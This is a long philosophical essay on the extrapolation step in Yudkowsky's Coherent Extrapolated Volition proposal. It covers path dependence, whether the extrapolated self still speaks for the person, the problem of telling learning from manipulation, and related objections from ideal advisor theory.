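# The extrapolation process in Coherent Extrapolated Volition: path dependence, identity, manipulation and mindcrime

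## What Coherent Extrapolated Volition asks an AI to compute

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act on the answers where they agree across different people. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into the AI, because they might get the principles wrong and leave humanity no way to correct them.

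Under CEV, an AI has to start from actual people, who make mistakes and disagree with each other, and work out what better-informed versions of them would want. Most of the philosophical problems with CEV arise in that calculation.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the calculation with a man called Fred, who has two boxes to choose from, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in several ways: Fred will be disappointed; he will predictably wish he had chosen the other box; all along he wanted whichever box held the diamond; and he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's usage,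 is box B. The case looks easy because all four descriptions lead to the same box.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what his volition implies for the code of a safe superintelligence. To answer, Fred would now need far more than one fact, including years of education, answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a sharper mind. If his life were run forward twice, the two later Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in either. Some of his present wishes still apply. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with them. CEV in effect depends on humanity sharing enough wishes that are as robust as this one.

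### From a mind to a range of wishes

The *extrapolation dynamic* is the procedure that takes a model of a person and returns what that person would want after certain improvements. Its input might be a complete readout of Fred's brain or a rougher model of his mind, plus whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Calling a program an extrapolation dynamic doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates sensibly. Yudkowsky remarks that someone could give the name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and infers his wishes from the movement of the leaves.

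The simplest improvement is knowledge. Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in a comment on a LessWrong essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson about CEV and older moral philosophy. The AI observes a man and builds a model that predicts his decisions. If he mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that he will drink it. If the AI can separate what the man values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs in the model with its own and run the model again. The model then predicts that he would choose water. This step depends on separating values from beliefs, and Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

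The next clause concerns thinking time. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends this clause to cover thinking better as well as longer, for instance with more computing power or more neurons.

The clause about being more the people we wish we were involves self-knowledge. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts others and needs to be stopped. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up this justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that wish would grow stronger over the years. When the AI predicts what Fred would think with less hatred, the predicted Fred is horrified at his former plan. Yudkowsky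 therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. That may be the right conclusion about Steve, but to reach it the AI has had to decide which part of Fred should correct the other.

Finally, the AI adds social growth. People form their opinions among other people, so a model of Fred reasoning alone in a padded cell would poorly predict what he would come to think. The AI must predict how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", and it may leave out influences they would not want it to follow.

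Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to define the right answer that the AI tries to predict. Someone inserts new knowledge into a person's mind, has the person think for a year, and observes what opinions he or she holds after fifty years of growing up. The AI predicts the result, in as much detail as it can and needs to, without carrying out any of these steps. Yudkowsky sets the problem up this way to make the answer a question of fact, which an AI could get more or less right without any moral insight of its own.

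His comment on LessWrong compares this with chess. Advice to make "good moves" is useless to someone writing a chess program, but a definition of a won position is useful because the program can search the possible continuations for one. With unlimited computing power it would play perfectly, and with less it can approximate perfect play. The thought experiment is meant to do for wishes what the definition of winning does for chess. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to CEV, because the rules of chess determine which positions can follow from which, while nothing in the thought experiment determines what happens to Fred during his fifty years.

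The AI computes a range of possible results for a whole population. Yudkowsky does not expect a single answer, and thinks quantum uncertainty may rule one out even in principle. The AI might conclude with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition under a perfect extrapolation. That could be enough to act on even if the AI could infer little about any one person.

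### Spread, muddle and distance

Three quantities describe how trustworthy an extrapolated wish is. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc and hoped to replace them with something more principled.

*Spread* is how far the possible results of extrapolating one person differ. If you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute, your volition has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction in what you want. If you would not want the banana once you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it, your volition is muddled. Better prediction can reduce some kinds of spread but not muddle, because the AI may foresee both reactions perfectly and still have no way to satisfy you.

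*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to your present self; it also reflects how firm the steps were that led there. Yudkowsky counts from your actual decision, which he calls ground zero, and distinguishes three grades:

- At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. Fred and box B belong here.
- At medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve in this grade.
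- At long distance, your present self would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky means blank incomprehension here, as opposed to outrage.

The improvements can increase or reduce spread. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that doubt affects many later choices, so extrapolating their wish to be better multiplies the possible results. But a man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, which would reduce spread.

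### Acting where wishes agree

*Coherence* is strong agreement between extrapolated wishes, not countered by strong disagreement. A majority does not always prevail. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. He expects extrapolation to bring people closer together, since many quarrels rest on factual errors, bad reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel out, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King adds up. He offers no evidence that these effects would outweigh whatever disagreements remain. If humanity wants nothing coherent, the AI must report that rather than force an answer.

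*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), illustrates partial agreement with a simpler example. In it, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings, because they would still disagree about those.

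In the original essay, Yudkowsky also argues that distance, spread and muddle should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle together make the extrapolation too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

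### A procedure that may replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a first version of the procedure that programmers write and that may then rewrite or replace itself. Its first task is to use humanity's extrapolated volition to determine what procedure people would want for extrapolating volitions or, more broadly, what code they would want to run. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore do not have to get everything right, but they must get enough right for the first version to answer this extremely complicated question. Yudkowsky grants that different starting versions might lead to different final ones.

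For the same reason, he starts from humanity as a whole instead of having the AI grant each person's extrapolated wish separately. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but on his account individual procedures cannot redesign the rules by which they interact, so any error the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the purpose of the essay within two days of writing it, and left the correction in the text. He had been treating CEV partly as a "Nice Place to Live", his term for a standing set of arrangements for humanity, and partly as a way to ask what arrangements humanity wants. He now kept only the second purpose for the initial dynamic. A rule that demands broad compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also takes broad compromise, so he reclassified the rules about coherence and influence, including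 the cheesecake rule, as features of a Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not stop people from moving to better rules. The 2004 proposal's caution about saying "yes" is therefore not a settled part of the design.

### Older theories of a person's good

Philosophers had long worked on the one-person version of this idea. In *Methods of Ethics*, a Victorian treatise, Sidgwick considered the view that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him. He noted that this makes a person's good a matter of actual or hypothetical fact. He found the view admissible, but thought it closer to common sense to include a dictate of reason. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, follows the idea forward to John Rawls, who in 1971 defined a person's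 good by the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. One difficulty is that well-informed people have different needs from ignorant ones. You might want caviar if you had a trained palate, but being served it without one does you no good. Peter Railton's remedy was to ask what your informed self would want your actual self to want or pursue. This makes the informed self an adviser, which is why the view is called *ideal advisor theory*. Norlin (1995) puts the test as a question: what would my fully informed self have me pursue? Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, wanted moral inquiry to be continuous with empirical inquiry. An AI designer has a practical reason to like the same feature, since a machine can at least try to predict a hypothetical fact.

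Muehlhauser and Williamson see a difference in purpose between ideal advisor theories and CEV. Ideal advisor theorists try to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so their accounts must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. CEV only has to find out what is good for people well enough for the AI to decide what kind of successor to build. An objection that refutes an ideal advisor theory's definition may therefore not show that CEV would fail.

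That is a fair defence against the complaint that an AI's predictions would be imperfect. It is weaker against the complaint that the thing to be predicted is unclear, because a prediction can be done "well enough" only if there is a definite result to predict. Arbital's companion article, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, presents Yudkowsky's further view that "right", for a given person at a given moment, refers to the result of extrapolating that person's way of making decisions. The complaint matters more on this view, because extrapolation also defines the value that the AI is trying to discover, and an unclear thought experiment would leave it with no definite answer to approximate.

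Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish idealizing from extrapolating. An idealized agent is defined by certain perfect qualities, such as infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent, the kind CEV uses, is what a particular person would be like after certain changes or experiences, and it need not be perfect. In his comment, Yudkowsky doubts that either operation, so defined, would be enough to get coherent advice from a messy human mind.

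The distinction matters because a process can change the desires it should be consulting. Sidgwick observed that some kinds of conduct change people's desires for the worse, and that a man may live as a contented pig until he dies without ever regretting it. He therefore based a person's good on what the person would desire *now* if they foresaw all the consequences. Fifty years of growing up weaken this link to present desires, because the wishes at the end belong to someone those years have shaped.

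### Where the proposal stands

Yudkowsky no longer proposes CEV as the first thing to build. The later Arbital article on CEV still describes it as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, provided its makers can align it with a very complicated goal. Its definition imagines people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, but it no longer includes their growing up together. For a first powerful AI, the article recommends a system with a limited task, and it suggests that a project's members might agree to attempt CEV with their second. A CEV system would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, its goal would be self-referential, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to specify without bringing in values.

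Yudkowsky was blunter in MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He called CEV unworkable on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too complicated to teach in one attempt. In a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, he wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV even with a long time to deliberate. These judgments are about whether anyone could build CEV. Whether the ideal itself is well defined and worth aiming at is a separate question. The answer depends on whether the order of the steps changes the result, whether the extrapolated person still speaks for the original, how the AI could tell learning from manipulation, and whether running the process would create and harm simulated people.

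## Whether the order of the steps changes the answer

If two copies of Fred learned the same facts and heard the same moral arguments in different orders, they might end up wanting different things. An extrapolation is *path dependent* if its result varies with the order or circumstances of the steps even when their content is the same. In CEV, the result could depend on the order in which a person hears arguments, and on whether the AI extrapolates each person before combining the results or combines people's present wishes before extrapolating. It could also depend on which reasonable starting procedure the programmers choose.

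### The order in which one person hears the arguments

The best-known statement of the problem is a comment under Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), an essay on what moral words refer to. Yudkowsky identifies what is right with a huge computation that nobody can write down. It includes a person's present values and the arguments that would sway that person. He can therefore regard his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

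A commenter called Marcello doubted that extrapolated volition would be coherent even for one person, because the order in which someone heard the arguments, and their mood at the time, could influence which arguments they came to trust. He wrote that human values are "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". "God-shatter" is Yudkowsky's name for the many separate desires that natural selection left in people. Peano Arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the order in which you prove theorems from them does not affect which theorems follow.

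Marcello also thought that the AI would need to make many moral judgments just to make its prediction. Brains sometimes settle a moral dilemma through competition between subsystems, and the result is little help to the AI if a cup of coffee would have changed it. There may be a fact about where each path leads, but the AI would still need a way to choose which path to follow.

He ended by asking what happens if a person who considers all the arguments can land in more than one *basin of attraction*, or if there are no basins. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place, like the land that drains into one lake.

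Yudkowsky replied that the AI should act only where coherence exists. In the same comments, he suggested extrapolating a single human into a spread of outcomes and looking for coherence within it. Together, these remarks give a usable rule in which the AI extrapolates the person through many different sequences of steps and acts only on what the resulting selves have in common.

In an example of the rule with invented numbers, a person's weight on impartial concern starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument A adds 0.2 if the weight is at least 0.5 when the person hears it. Argument B subtracts 0.2 if the weight is at most 0.5 when the person hears it. An argument has no effect if its condition isn't met.

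| Order | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If argument A comes first, the weight rises to 0.7, where argument B no longer works. If B comes first, the weight falls to 0.3, where A no longer works. A policy that the person endorses at any weight of 0.2 or more passes in both orders, so the AI may act on it. A policy that needs 0.6 passes only when A comes first, so the AI leaves it alone. So far the rule does what Yudkowsky wanted. But when the person goes through the arguments again in the same order, the weight moves to 0.9 if A comes first and 0.1 if B does. The first policy now fails when B comes first, so the AI may no longer act on it. Longer extrapolation can therefore reduce the number of policies the AI may act on.

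The result in this example depends heavily on the exact starting point. A person who starts at 0.51 ends up at 0.71 after one round in either order, and one who starts at 0.49 ends up at 0.29, so a slight change of mood can matter as much as the order. If A instead worked from 0.4 upwards and B from 0.6 downwards, the order would matter for everyone who started between those values. Under other assumptions the two versions would converge again, for instance if a third argument pulled extreme weights towards the middle. Yudkowsky expects knowledge and thought to increase agreement, which is in effect a guess that human reflection works more like this last case.

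### Whether anything would be left to act on

Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that Yudkowsky's reply assumed what was in doubt. He asked what fraction of all possible computations give the same final answer whatever the order of the inputs, and why human morality should belong to that small class. He saw plenty of empirical evidence that it doesn't, but cited none. He added that anyone who also expects the order to matter should build something else, or at least have a plan for an AI that halts without giving any output.

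One participant in the thread answered that most people would not want to be turned into paperclips. Dai replied that they have not yet heard the argument that would make them want it. Dai added that a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement exists even though all moral arguments so far come from humans, who are not very inventive. Another participant noted that various people already profess to welcome the disassembly of present-day humans if it helps powerful intelligent life fill the universe sooner. These cases show that arguments can lead some people to surprisingly extreme views. They are weak evidence that arguments could persuade nearly everyone, which would be necessary for such a wish to become coherent.

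Dai's other possibility is harder to answer. Perhaps most sequences of arguments lead to the same few conclusions, but this agreement has no moral importance. Evolution did not design human minds to hear all possible moral arguments, so the conclusions they converge on might be accidental, and horrifying from our current perspective. Yudkowsky's rule screens out conclusions that depend on the order of the arguments, but it would let through a bad conclusion that every order reached.

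Someone else asked whether "not act" is a meaningful option for a *singleton*, an agent so powerful that nobody can rival it. An AI that shuts itself down leaves the matter to others, but if it keeps running the world and declines to intervene in a dispute, it has allowed whatever happens next.

On many questions, informed people might be able to correct for order effects themselves. They would learn that the order of arguments had shaped their values, dislike the fact, and reflect until they reached something more stable. But the version of the person at 0.7 and the version at 0.3 would begin the correction with different values, and each might conclude that the other had been misled. Both could know that the order had influenced them and still not know which order was right.

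### Many informed selves and no judge

Philosophers had met a similar difficulty in ideal advisor theory. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it is unworkable to identify a person's good with the preferences they would have if fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out his objections and ask which also threaten CEV.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection begins with the fact that a person's outlook changes over time. The fully informed versions of you from different years may therefore give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary. Combining them requires some way to weigh one version's wishes against another's, which is the old problem of comparing different people's well-being, but within a single life. You could claim that all the versions would agree, but that claim needs its own defence.

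Sobel objects that you can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. For example, after thirty years in a monastery, you may be unable to find out what gambling is like for a gambler. The most plausible remedy he finds is for the advisor to live each life in turn, with amnesia after each one, and to recover all the memories at the end.

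The amnesia keeps earlier lives from influencing later ones, so it removes one kind of order effect. Sobel replies that the problem returns when the advisor regains the memories. The advisor then recalls each life from an outlook shaped by all of them, and suddenly remembering a life that way may be very unlike having lived it. He also objects that the process might drive the advisor insane. Stipulating that the advisor stays sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to you to speak for you would go insane too.

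Muehlhauser and Williamson answer with a *parliamentary model*, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different developmental paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. This combines their views, and no member needs amnesia because each lives only one life. Yudkowsky, commenting on their essay, finds the model attractive less as a plausible ultimate theory of ethics than as a procedure that sounds computable and turns several possible volitions into one coherent output.

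Trading votes lets a parliament pass policies that the coherence rule would forbid. In the illustration, members at 0.7 favor the policy that needs 0.6, and members at 0.3 oppose it. If the second group cares more about some other question, the two groups can trade votes, and the policy passes. The AI is then carrying out a bargain between a person's possible selves rather than discovering what they all want.

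No member of the parliament has lived every life, so members may misjudge how good some features of their own lives are. Muehlhauser and Williamson leave open whether the parliament would still know enough to produce a Nice Place to Live. They also worry that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, selecting members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Simulating the members accurately also raises moral problems. Finally, someone must decide how many seats to give each path. The bargaining will go differently if three quarters of the members heard argument B first, and nothing about the person determines that proportion.

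### Extrapolating people before or after combining them

The AI also has to combine different people's values, and it can do so early or late. Muehlhauser and Williamson quote a variant of CEV from Tarleton (2010), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, called "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". The AI first corrects each person's factual errors and works out the results of their reflection. Once this process is complete, the extrapolated people negotiate a joint utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes for the superintelligence to pursue. In the 2004 proposal, people instead influence one another as they grow up during the extrapolation.

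Infants show how much can depend on the order of the steps. Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month-old's own psychology contains no plan to become an adult; that plan comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant alone might arrive at a "super-infant" that never wanted what adults would call rescue. If the AI includes other people's wishes earlier in the extrapolation, those wishes can keep the infant developing towards ordinary adulthood. Yudkowsky preferred this result but admitted that a later civilisation might disagree.

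*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends constructing humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterwards, the opposite order from Tarleton's variant. It imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies predict very little about who is rude or compassionate in daily life. They predict more about how each would vote or give to charity, and most about how each would redesign the universe with complete power. At that scale, what one of them considers ideal is likely to seem terrible to another. Since the wish to be a better person draws heavily on such distant ideals, the essay concludes that more extrapolation makes coherence harder.

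In a reply under the essay, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky questions whether ideology would have so much influence. The AI would give the model of a fundamentalist the AI's own expectations about what will happen and see what the person chose in concrete situations, rather than tell the model that God does not exist and record the angry response. Abstract ideals would then count mainly where they affected those choices. The commenter concedes that he had not formulated the issue explicitly when he devised the proposal and is still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

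Other commenters disagreed about how to interpret everyday agreement. One thought that social pressure makes people's behavior converge much faster than their values. If so, an AI that combines people early may mistake shared behavior for shared values. Another expected people to compromise, and cited a historical trend towards cooperation as a reason to extrapolate first.

Each order handles one kind of disagreement better. If two people disagree because one of them thinks a glass of bleach is water, the AI should correct the mistake before it looks for agreement. If they agree now and would disagree only after developing incompatible ideas of what the universe should be like, the AI will find more agreement by combining their volitions early. To choose between the orders on principle, the programmers would need to know which kind of disagreement matters more, which is one of the things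 they hoped the AI would find out.

### The programmers' starting point

Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might lead to different final procedures, which he calls "different self-consistent attractors". A procedure is an attractor in this sense if an AI using it to work out what procedure people would want arrives at the same procedure. Each attractor would be the best procedure by its own standard. The starting definitions might also all converge on essentially the same procedure.

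Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting and final procedures, extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, and see whether one stood out. If several remained, he was content with any that led to a Nice Place to Live. He wrote that small accidents, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, affect the future anyway, and he offered to roll dice for the program's random seeds. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the programmers have *some* influence, but it is less reassuring about choices whose effects they can foresee, because they may prefer a particular outcome.

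The starting definition also has to avoid circularity. In Yudkowsky's example, you cannot ask what definition of the nonsense word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. Similarly, an AI cannot define wisdom by asking your wiser self what wisdom is, because it would need the definition to find that self. It can instead ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. It can then use that definition to find a wiser self, who can propose a second definition, and so on, while the AI tracks the growing distance from the original person.

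Such a series may reach a steady state, where the definition stops changing, but that state need not be unique. In the illustration, if the weight must stay between 0 and 1, further rounds bring one version to 1 and the other to 0, where they stay.

Order also matters within one person's extrapolation. The AI must ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count in his volition before it asks what kind of AI his volition wants. Another ordering problem arises because CEV decides what to do by looking ahead to the future, and its own actions are one of the main influences on that future. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still considering how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

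If the first procedure finds no coherence, Yudkowsky would allow a limited search. The AI may vary how far it extrapolates, looking for a point where medium-distance wishes agree and more distant ones do not block them. If that fails, it may try one other order of evaluation, and if that fails too, it must give up. It must search only for coherence and accept an adequate result instead of looking for the best one. A *Last Judge* would check that the answer makes sense. This person looks at the predicted outcome once and can only approve it or stop it.

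These limits are meant to keep the search from producing false agreement. With enough procedures to try, an AI could probably find one that made almost any population look coherent. Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to programmers who reject an outcome and try a different design. He would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Sixteen tries would give them four bits, and he regards anyone who needs that many as incompetent.

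Even the small search gives the programmers some power, because their choice of how far to extrapolate can determine whether the AI can act on a policy. In the illustration, an AI that stops after one round can act on the policy that needs a weight of 0.2, but one that continues for a second round cannot.

### Settling for one good answer among many

A decade after Marcello's comment, the commenter orthonormal returned to it with a different defence, based on a class of reasonable procedures. In one of them, the AI emulates a thousand copies of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who live together comfortably and immortally and discuss what to do with the universe. When a large supermajority supports a workable plan, the AI carries it out. Orthonormal agrees that slightly different procedures in this class might lead to different basins, but would still consider it a pretty good outcome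 if a random draw from the class, honestly carried out, determined the future. Many different outcomes can be acceptable even if some, such as paperclips, are not.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks CEV fails unless it has a unique result. People often choose a career or a city without thinking that only one choice could have been right. But the reply assumes that nearly every procedure in the class produces a good result, and Dai's worry was that reflection might produce a horrifying one. A thousand copies of one thoughtful man also start with far more in common than eight billion people do. Orthonormal admits to having no ready answer if most of the procedures would defer and delegate forever without producing a plan.

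Another commenter had proposed weighting each basin by the share of starting points and argument orders that lead to it. They also warned that our confidence in reflection comes from short chains of thought, which may be a poor guide to the very long ones an AI would have to follow.

That warning suggests keeping the extrapolation modest. The AI could work out what people would want if they were somewhat cleverer and much better informed, without trying to find where unlimited reflection would end. Small improvements may shift people's wishes in a consistent direction even if unlimited reflection has no single endpoint. Parts of the 2004 essay fit this approach. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave the rest to them, and that medium-distance wishes are more likely to converge when the need is obvious. The AI might not need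 a very detailed extrapolation to provide such aid.

But he also wanted CEV to look far enough ahead to find moral errors that nobody has noticed yet, such as normal practices of today that will one day seem as terrible as slavery does now. In 2008 he wrote that he would probably aim to bridge gaps at least as large as the one between Archimedes and the modern world. A slightly better-informed Archimedes might well have gone on accepting slavery. An AI could try to cross the gap in a series of modest steps, with each new procedure choosing the next, but enough steps would make the path long again, with as many places to branch.

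## Whether the extrapolated self is still you, and how to tell learning from manipulation

Each step in an extrapolation gives more influence to someone the original person has never met and might not understand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem by taking "full information" literally. No human brain could hold everything there is to know, so a fully informed version of him would need something like a galaxy-sized brain. He calls this descendant "galaxy Joe".

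Galaxy Joe shows Joe the world he would most like to create. Light bounces in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe can only say that it is a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and that it probably isn't conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe, but he still has to decide whether to trust that procedure.

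Galaxy Joe may not be the same person as Joe. Carlsmith thinks this might not matter, because a looser link such as psychological continuity could be enough to make galaxy Joe's wishes relevant. But someone who slides into a cult over ten years also has psychological continuity with their earlier self. Carlsmith also asks what would happen if you added knowledge and intelligence to a dog called Fido until you had a galaxy-sized mind. Few people would ask that mind whether to put Fido down. If developing from Fido doesn't give it authority over him, then something other than developing from Joe must give galaxy Joe authority over Joe.

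In Yudkowsky's terms, galaxy Joe's wish is at long distance, because no explanation of it would make sense to Joe. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he wanted "a comprehensible reason" for doing so, and would have left the decision to people's medium-distance selves. He set a much stricter limit for humans helping each other. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Humans need this rule because they predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for other people's good. A superintelligence might predict much better, but even if Joe were certain what galaxy Joe would want, he could still doubt that galaxy Joe should decide.

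### Whether an ideal self has authority over you

Connie Rosati raised this doubt about ideal advisor theories in her 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin reports that she argued a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. According to Beaulieu's 1997 thesis on such objections, Rosati also claimed that the judgments of our fully informed selves have no normative authority for us. She thought these theories deal badly with the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the theories can take them into account.

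CEV already does something like this, since it includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. That gives ideals a place in the calculation, but the AI still has to decide what to do when an ideal conflicts with another motive. Yudkowsky concedes that CEV has no moral authority and writes that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match its output. He guesses that CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. This modest role fits an AI that gives emergency aid better than it fits one that replaces the puppies with mirrors.

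Muehlhauser and Williamson also discuss Sobel's fourth objection, that an ideal self used to a near-perfect existence might conclude that its limited original would be better off dead. The ideal self might see the original's life as you might see your own after severe brain damage, judging it by what you had lost and overlooking what was still good in it. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that death can sometimes be good for someone, so their worry is that the ideal self's judgment would be biased. They doubt that the parliamentary model removes this bias, and every member of the parliament could share it.

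In a comment on their essay, Yudkowsky traces the bias to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position. Losses typically count 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. Because this habit can produce circular preferences, he thinks the AI would have to replace it with direct judgments of outcomes anyway. The AI would also give the extrapolated self an accurate model of the original, including how much the original enjoys being alive. This answer works if the habit is only a bias, but a person may sincerely care that life gets better over time, and then the AI would be removing one of their values.

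Another commenter answers that the ideal self would recommend raising the original to its own level, not death. That may not reassure Joe, because if the improvement turns him into galaxy Joe, the advice is to replace him with someone he cannot understand.

### What in a person can grow wiser

The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint asks what a person must contain for extrapolation to make them wiser. A robot vacuum has a map, a planning program and a fixed goal. If you give it a map of the whole planet and a faster planner, it will clean more floors, but its goal will stay the same. People sometimes change their goals when they understand their place in the world better. Flint argues that nobody has a theory of what makes this possible.

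Without such a theory, it is hard to know whether the AI's model of a person is good enough to extrapolate. Flint imagines a program that only records which words tend to follow which in his tweets. Such a program plainly leaves out whatever in him could become wise. A modern language model trained on someone's writing would capture more, but it is unclear how much is enough.

The AI also has to know which part of the extrapolated person to consult. It would seem foolish to run the world according to a wise person's dreams, yet dreams and desires come from the same mind. Flint wants to know why desires are a better guide, and he finds no explanation in the writings on CEV.

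His last example is a civilisation that believes in astrology and adjusts its simulated world until the planets govern people's lives there. A person who spends a long time in that world will learn that astrology is true. CEV has some protection against this because it is supposed to use the AI's own beliefs, which might be more accurate than the designers'. But if the designers have built their mistake into the AI and refuse on principle to look at the result, they may be unable to tell whether it is wisdom or nonsense.

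### Persuasion without a fixed point

The robot vacuum's goal is written down in one place, so engineers can improve everything else and check that the goal has stayed the same. Carlsmith makes this point with a machine that maximizes paperclips. An AI can't simply read a person's values in this way, because they are tangled up with beliefs, habits and feelings. The extrapolation is supposed to produce a coherent set of values from this tangle for the first time, so the AI has no original set to compare with the result when it looks for *value drift*, a change in values that the original person would have reason to reject.

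Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Joe, an altruist, learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would say that it had shown him a better way to live, but today he might call it brainwashing. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, because it gives their brains such a strong reward. The machine may have addicted them or taught them how good bliss is.

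Yudkowsky considers a similar case in his comment on the ideal advisor essay. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that prediction as a reason to give it to him. He would rather the AI evaluate possible futures by his *current* values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. This gives a sensible answer about the bliss machine. But people who have never wanted children may come to love a child intensely, and the same method might give that love too little weight. The method is also hard to reconcile with the 2004 thought experiment, which relies on the opinions a person would have after fifty years of growing up.

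One possible test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could convince you of anything, you have little reason to trust what he did convince you of. Carlsmith points out that some ordinary attachments fail this test, since you would have loved a different family or home town if you had grown up in it. A dangerous idea may pass the test, because it persuades people only by its particular content. The novel might pass for this reason, since a different message in the same style might convert nobody.

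### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers whether an AI could define a legitimate procedure independently of the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes of an idealized version of them.

The obvious way to leave attitudes out of the extrapolation is to give the person all the facts, which corrects mistakes about how to get what they want. A man who takes his robot puppy to the park because he believes it is conscious would stop if he knew it wasn't. But facts alone don't resolve a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake, and the order in which he learns them might still affect the result. Designers could also require vivid imagination, empathy or calm, but these requirements favor some values over others. An angry person may care more about an injustice than a calm one, and no fact shows which state is better for judging it.

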